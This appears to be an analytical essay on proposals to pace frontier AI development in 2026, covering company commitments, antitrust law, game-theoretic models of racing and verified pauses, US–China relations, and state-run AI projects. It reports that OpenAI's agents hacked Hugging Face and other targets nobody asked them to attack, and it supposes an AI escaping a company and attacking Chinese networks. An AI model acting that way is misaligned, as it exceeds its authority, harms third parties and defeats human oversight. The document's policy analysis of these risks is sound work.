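### The proposals of autumn 2026

Employees of frontier AI companies asked for something stronger before their bosses did. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory added that this "works only if it is done internationally". The signatories did not ask for a slowdown itself.

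On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for the slowdown itself. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. And OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was just as badly aligned could take over much of the internet. He thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and proposed three steps:

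1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer admits evaluators who check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, and take the difficulty of verifying them seriously.

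Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the idea, and Hassabis backed it. Agreeing on details was harder. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicts that OpenAI will get a "reality check" on how difficult pacing is.

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without people. He still opposes a complete stop and wants to keep export controls on China.

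Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and as people become more capable. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) describes the plan as a series of steps, with safeguards in place before each one.

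A limit of this kind needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. If a model always gave the word that comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A better model might give that word one chance in three, for a perplexity of 3. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of this number, the pretraining loss:

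loss = ln(perplexity), so ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10

Companies could, for example, promise not to train a model with a loss below 1.10 until they could monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought this would be much better than limiting compute alone, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same compute.

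On 4 December Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, published the company's own loss curve in return in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan doubts that loss is a sufficient measure, because it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could put its compute into that stage and keep improving its models.

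### What the companies have actually done

| Company | What it has done | What it has only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Begun work with embedded evaluators; delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks; adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones; published its loss curve | A law on frontier AI, common limits in democracies, coordination with China |
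| OpenAI | Published its loss curve back to GPT-3.5; halted the rollout of a model in September | Capability limits that rise with safeguards |
| Google and xAI | Signed the Accord | Their leaders have endorsed pacing in general terms |

*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the delay and the waiting period come from Amodei's second essay. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. The six-week delay is about a fifth of the seven-month American lead over China, so it is a real sacrifice if the company doesn't make up the time. The 14-day wait is shorter, but it slows research directly, which a government review before release usually doesn't.

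Anthropic has also published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic expects these figures to change if companies coordinate on the pace of development, so they could be used to check whether a promised slowdown was happening.

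Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position. These measures also don't bind rivals. In Gan's earlier model of three companies, restraint by one company achieved only 27% of what a common rule would.

### Antitrust and self-interest

American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to hold back their products, even for a good cause. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court said it should take such concerns to Congress. An agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to train more slowly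 could meet the same objection.

Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and want to structure safety talks so that companies can hold them in the meantime. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a broad exemption could let a few dominant companies agree on much more than safety. Congress could avoid that problem by setting the limits itself, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Pachocki suggests that each company adopt the common limits individually. That is legally safer than a contract, though a court might still infer an agreement if the companies had discussed the limits before they all adopted them.

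Others object that Anthropic would profit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race when Amodei wrote his essay, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A limit on everyone would help keep Anthropic in front, and could also protect established companies from newcomers.

The six-week delay is some evidence against this, because a company that only wanted to preserve its position would have no reason to slow down before its rivals. But it doesn't settle Karpf's main question, whether the industry should police itself at all, because even a sincere chief executive has investors to satisfy. Amodei partly conceded the point by asking for a law in November.

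### When companies can trust each other to slow down

Companies that want to slow down may still fail to do it together. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. More development raises a company's profits but risks a disaster that ends the profits of both. If another month of development would raise future profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, a company keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. If the risk rises to 4%, it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops soon too.

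If each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the risk exceeds the gain, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If detection takes too long, both companies may race until disaster is certain. If it happens fairly quickly but not immediately, they do stop, but they may go past that point first because each wants proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

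Trust matters as much as speed. A company may suspect that its rival would never stop. When this suspicion is strong, both companies always keep racing until disaster, and when it is weak, two reasonable companies will almost certainly stop. When it is moderate, better monitoring can worsen the outcome before improving it, because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped becomes a better option than stopping first.

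Real companies can slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where safety research advances at a steady rate and danger arises whenever capabilities are ahead of it. Suppose that safety advances half as fast as companies can race. Suppose also that a month of full-speed development raises a company's profits by 2%, and a month of its rival's lowers them by 1%. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever capabilities are ahead, two thresholds determine what happens:

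Lower threshold: (1 − ½) × (2% − 1%) = 0.5% a month

Upper threshold: (1 − ½) × 2% = 1% a month

Below 0.5%, the companies can't sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5% and 1%, they may pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1%, pacing can last, and racing regardless of the danger no longer makes sense for either company. So companies can slow down voluntarily only if they believe the danger is fairly large. Faster safety research also helps because it lowers both thresholds.

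Companies usually have better models inside the building than the ones they sell, which makes cheating easier. If a model stays hidden for four months, a company could race at full speed while its rival kept to half speed, and gain two months of progress before the rival noticed:

4 months × (1 − ½) = 2 months

When the risk is between the two thresholds, pacing lasts only if this hidden period is short enough. An embedded evaluator who reports internal progress shortens it, which is probably the best argument for Amodei's first step. But the rival must believe the evaluator. OpenAI might accept METR's word about Anthropic, but Beijing would probably treat an American evaluator at DeepSeek as a spy.

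### One defection, step by step

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to pause. The follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

Gan gives each outcome a value. If both countries pause, each gets 2.5. If both race, each gets 1.0. If one cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Suppose the follower cheats a year into the agreement:

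1. Both countries have stopped training stronger models, but they continue safety research and their stock of compute doubles every six months.
2. In month 12 the follower secretly restarts in a hidden data centre. It is as far behind as ever, but with more compute it now needs only 8.6 months to catch up.
3. Inspectors look for violations. At a detection rate of 4.5% a month, they have a 32% chance of finding this one within 8.6 months.
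4. If they find it in time, the leader restarts too. The threat is believable because the leader gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. The follower also gets 1.0.
5. If they don't, the follower draws level with the leader and gets 3.2.

On average, cheating is therefore worth:

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

The follower would get 2.5 by complying, so slightly more monitoring is enough to deter it. An alarm ten months after the restart would come too late, although the same delay would have been acceptable at the start of the pause.

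Inspections cost money, and the countries need more of them as compute grows:

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.5% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | 0.70 |

Since racing is worth 1.0, the agreement is no longer worth its cost after month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never sign. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the agreement ends earlier, at month 10.9. The countries can extend the agreement, to month 25.5 in Gan's example, by also committing to the same safety research and checking that both do it.

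These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. When Gan instead uses the much higher risks of the underlying takeoff scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. It can't start earlier because racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than respond to it. The example also assumes that temporarily overtaking the leader is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still reach the final milestone first.

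Deterrence is also weaker than it sounds, because a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost far more than either country gains from the agreement. The basic problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Even if both countries keep their promises perfectly, they have less time each month to respond if one of them later breaks its promise.

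### Holding China back while asking for its help

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants China to cooperate on safety but also wants to keep it behind. Anthropic wrote in May that the main task was to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying that he is doing so. Beijing also complained of fearmongering. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful.

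Bauschard accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, and Gan's results support this. If American companies all followed the rule that would be best without a foreign rival, the foreign rival would overtake them after about 13.6 months. Some domestic limits could increase the danger. Gan tests one that makes researchers use older models, a stronger version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68% when there is no foreign rival, but raises the global chance from 80% to 87% when a rival is racing. This limit mostly slows development late in the takeoff, so the rival catches up when models are most dangerous. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period, limiting research to 5% of compute and giving 25% to safety, lowers the global chance to 41%.

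Controls on chips and distillation could make restraint safer by giving the leader more time. If the follower learned from the leader half as fast, it would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. An agreement between near equals is harder to keep, because a follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. That is too short for any agreement at Gan's standard monitoring cost.

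But holding China back also gives it less reason to sign an agreement. In the main example, each country expects half the control over AI if they race. If the leader expected 60%, the agreement would last 2.9 months instead of 18.9, because the follower would gain less by cooperating and be more tempted to cheat. Amodei's two aims therefore partly conflict. Export controls can allow more time for negotiations, but Washington would still have to offer China enough to make an agreement worth keeping.

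The Toda Peace Institute argued in June that the governance of such serious risks can't stop at the borders of a coalition of democracies. It proposed a United Nations process on verification and a body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

### A hotline and a refusal

The two governments have done less than the companies asked for. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Days later, Trump refused to work with China on AI safety.

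The hotline may be useful in an emergency. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, a quick call could keep Beijing from mistaking the attack for an act of war. But each government reports only what it wants the other to know, so the hotline can't reveal a hidden data centre.

China would also need to believe that the United States wouldn't abuse a large lead. Patell and Guest discuss two reasons why it might not:

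- **Power changes what a promise is worth.** A president who breaks a public promise may lose some reputation, but powerful AI could make the gains from breaking it much larger than that loss.
- **Intentions change.** China might trust one president and fear the next, or expect the same president to become more aggressive as the advantage grows.

More promises of the same kind wouldn't help much. Patell and Guest think measures that make aggression difficult or impossible would be more convincing, although the strongest ones depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Companies could help by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. If China is unsure whether AI can deliver such dominance, modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war.

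### What companies can agree on and what needs states

| Measure | Who can do it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Publish figures on loss, compute and research | Each company alone | Rivals learn from them |
| Admit embedded evaluators | Each company alone | A foreign rival may not trust them |
| Share safety tests and news of vulnerabilities | Companies together, to some extent across borders | Trade secrets and export rules |
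| Limit the speed of development jointly | Companies with their government's approval, or a legislature | Antitrust law and companies that refuse |
| Count chips and inspect data centres abroad | Governments | Secrecy and national security |
| Respond to a foreign violation | Governments | Making the threat believable |

Chinese and American developers could do more of the first three without waiting for a treaty. For example, if Moonshot and OpenAI published comparable figures, each country would have a better idea of how fast the other was progressing. But published figures can be false, and a company has no right to search a data centre in another country.

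Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The agreement would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, and it relies heavily on verification because the parties don't trust each other. The AI Futures Project has a similar plan, which Gan uses as a test case. Inspectors would count each country's chips and audit its data centres, and both countries would pause AI development at the level of top human experts for five years, from 2035 to 2040. That is more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example, so the two governments would have to make inspections much cheaper or find new reasons to cooperate well before the pause ended.

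## Whether a state-run project would race less

Governments could negotiate a pause in AI development more easily if they ran the projects themselves. An American president would now have to promise that several private companies would stop, and then make them stop. Some people conclude that the government should run the most advanced AI work itself, as it did with the atomic bomb. But replacing the companies would achieve little if a state-run project raced just as hard.

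### From partnership to public ownership

The proposals differ in how much the government would own and how many projects would remain:

- The companies stay private while the government gains control of them bit by bit. *Soft Nationalization* predicts this outcome and considers a full takeover unlikely in an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding. Washington's measures of 2026 fit the prediction fairly well.
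- The government becomes a shareholder. In June 2026 President Trump said that it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to make the largest AI firms hand half their stock to a public fund with votes and board seats.
- A single national project absorbs the companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that Washington would come to want one. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI its top recommendation, as AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* recounts.
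- National laboratories replace failed companies. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would have Congress oversee the research and local utilities run the data centres.
- The United States, its democratic allies and the companies build one project together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models this on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and Washington has the last word. It would start with one pilot model and absorb the remaining projects if that went well.
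- Many governments develop AGI together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for this.

Some of the companies' leaders are open to a state-run project. Sam Altman said in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

Buying the companies would be extremely expensive. At their valuations of autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost:

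$1.5 trillion + $1.25 trillion = $2.75 trillion, or about 9% of a year's GDP

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would wait until investors had abandoned the companies, which would make them much cheaper. But by then, the lack of money would already have slowed the race.

A public fund that held shares without control might speed up AI development, since its dividends would give voters a reason to want AI revenue to grow. But a fund that owned half of every leading developer would gain nothing when one took business from another, so it could sensibly vote to slow them all.

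### What one decision-maker could do

Merging the American companies would end the contest between them. In Gan's model, three American companies facing one Chinese rival would delay by a month only if doing so reduced the hazard by at least 10.6%. If the three merged, that threshold would fall to 5.0%, which is still 20 times what a common rule would require. A government might accept an even smaller reduction, because it has reason to count harm to its own citizens that a company leaves out.

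Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons to expect a smaller benefit. Teams inside one project can still race each other. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. And the government could restrain several companies by regulation without merging them.

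The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A single project could pool American compute and lengthen the US lead, which would leave more time to be careful later. But politicians who had created a project to beat China would find it hard to pause that project, even with a long lead.

Better security is a stronger argument for a state project. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a hostile state, from stealing a model. A government project could vet its staff, ban personal phones and make people work in windowless rooms. But thieves would try harder to get in, and the government could order private companies to take many of the same precautions.

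A state project could also help with treaties. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) draws on research finding that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. Today a company may train its next model in the same data centre that serves its customers. Inspectors could more easily identify a separate government site. But if that site also did military work, the government would have more secrets to protect and might refuse to let inspectors in.

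### What a rival would make of it

Katzke and Futerman's main objection is to using a national project to win the race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Supporters of such a project usually argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, China couldn't safely let the United States finish. China would keep up if its spies could steal the technology, and might attack the project if the spies couldn't.

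Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out:

1. China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
2. The United States might hide its progress. This seems unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres.
3. China might expect to win. But that requires a close race, which leaves no time for safety.

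Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a country would attack a rival's AI project. Many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear power would hesitate to bomb another over research that looked harmless. An attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, or during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

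China seems more likely to respond by speeding up its own programme than by going to war. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race to superintelligence if talk of a race takes hold. An official American project would be much stronger evidence of hostile intent than anything a company has done, and it could lead Beijing to pool its developers' compute.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with lightly regulated companies. They judge that the national project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people can get hold of dangerous models, but raises the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high either way. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, so they have little sympathy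 for either option.

Belfield ranks private, national and US-led allied projects on seven qualities:

| Quality | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a hostile race | Allied | Private | National |
| Keeping the peace | Allied | Private | National |
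| Resistance to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

The rankings are one researcher's opinion, but the argument for an allied project is interesting. Allies would want information and a say before they paid, which would make it harder to hide a surprise attack or a reckless decision. Such a project has probably become less feasible since 2024, because in June 2026 Washington cut off its allies, along with everyone else, from Anthropic's best models.

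### Power, staff and outside checks

Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. When several companies are building AI, people at rival labs have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. A single project would have no such rivals, and it wouldn't need to sell its best systems to compete. A small group could keep those systems for itself or secretly train them to obey one person, which would make a coup easier.

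A private company can refuse to let the government use its AI for some purposes, and a state-run project would remove that check. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. If the Pentagon had owned Claude, no supplier could have refused. The check is weak, however, since OpenAI took the classified work.

A state project might also work more slowly. Belfield expects strict security to hurt recruitment and research, and American laboratories rely heavily on foreign researchers who might not get clearance. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would cut pay to civil-service levels and let dissatisfied employees leave. These effects may appeal to people who want slower AI development, but they would slow only one country, and employees who left could take their knowledge to a remaining private company or a foreign one.

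Forethought concludes, very tentatively, that a single Western project would do more harm than good. It thinks how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. That seems right, and it weakens the case for a state takeover, because one rule for all AI companies could end most of the race among domestic companies while leaving several of them to watch one another. The case for a state project is strongest if Congress can't pass such a rule, but a Congress that can't regulate AI companies may not supervise a secret project well either.

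### When countries are the only players

Several models leave companies out and ask whether two governments would choose to race. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. A state should then hold back if:

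10*p* ≥ 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so *p* ≥ 1/9

An 11% chance that the rival will cooperate is enough to make cooperating worthwhile, but this result depends on racing alone being worth only 2. In Gan's example of a pause, a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2 and one that complies gets 2.5, so a country would be tempted to cheat even if it fully trusted its rival to comply. The disagreement is about whether a country does better by winning the race alone than by cooperating.

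The answer can vary in the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), where each of two states either races or pauses to take full precautions. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose *C*. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Pausing slows a state down but doesn't take it out of the contest, so one state still wins even if both pause.

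Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and luck plays a small part. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance to 82%. The two choices are equally good when:

0.5 = 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so *C* ≈ 1.6

If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Above that ratio, each pauses if it expects the other to, and above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. These thresholds and the ones in the table follow from Roussel and colleagues' formulas.

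| Two equally capable states | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause, whatever they expect, if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage falls to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but luck matters twice as much | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The result can be different when one state is ahead. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability in this model. If one state leads by 0.2 and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, because the leader's advantage lets it be cautious and the follower still hopes to overtake. American opponents of a slowdown fear this outcome.

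A government that expected a catastrophe to destroy its country would presumably put *C* far above 8.9, and in the model it would then pause without any treaty. Neither government has paused, so both probably think a catastrophe is less likely or less terrible than it is in the model. Roussel and colleagues argue that officials are becoming more concerned, but much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's order on AI testing, which has since been rescinded.

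These conclusions change if companies make the decisions. A company that counts only its own value can't lose more than everything it has, which puts *C* at 0. In the table's first case, it would pause only if the winner's advantage fell below about 0.39 and its rival paused too. Executives also care about staying alive, but investors' returns don't measure that. Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to make restraint harder, and acknowledge that elections and rivalries inside a country can override its long-term interest.

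The effects in the table should have the same direction for companies, because a smaller prize, a larger role for luck and a greater fear of catastrophe make any competitor more willing to wait. The claim that a moratorium can serve a nation's interest also still holds, but it is advice for a government, which must then make its companies obey.

State control doesn't guarantee caution in these models either. Katzke and Futerman imagine the US government estimating a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, which could cause human extinction, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If the government considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it would build the superintelligence.

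### The nuclear record

The American government controlled all the work on the Manhattan Project. By late 1944 its investigators had found that Germany, its main rival, was nowhere near having an atomic bomb, but the project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left because of this finding, but hardly anyone else did.

After the first Soviet test in 1949, a committee of government scientists advised against a crash programme to build the more powerful hydrogen bomb, but President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. Two years later the government opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos, so state ownership didn't end competition within the country. By 1967 the United States had more than 31,000 warheads, and the Soviet Union later had about 40,000. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of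 nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers. Belfield thinks secrecy made the build-up worse because few people could challenge false alarms such as the missile gap.

State control also made treaties possible. Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. This was simpler because they owned the missiles. But such agreements came slowly. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The first treaty to limit the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, 27 years after the first bomb, whereas the most dangerous period of AI development lasts 18 months in Gan's baseline.

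Governments can break the treaties they sign. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Governments have also cooperated usefully without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI companies could share safety methods in the same way without being nationalised.

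Gibbons (2026) warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and the two technologies do differ greatly. Unlike a bomb, AI can help design its successor and is useful to banks and hospitals. Chemical weapons may be a better guide to whether a government must own an industry before it can make promises about it. The treaty banning them lets international inspectors into private chemical factories, so governments needed legal power over the companies but not ownership. However, those companies had little to lose because they made their money from other products. A treaty limiting frontier AI would restrict the product that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on, so they would have far more reason to resist it.
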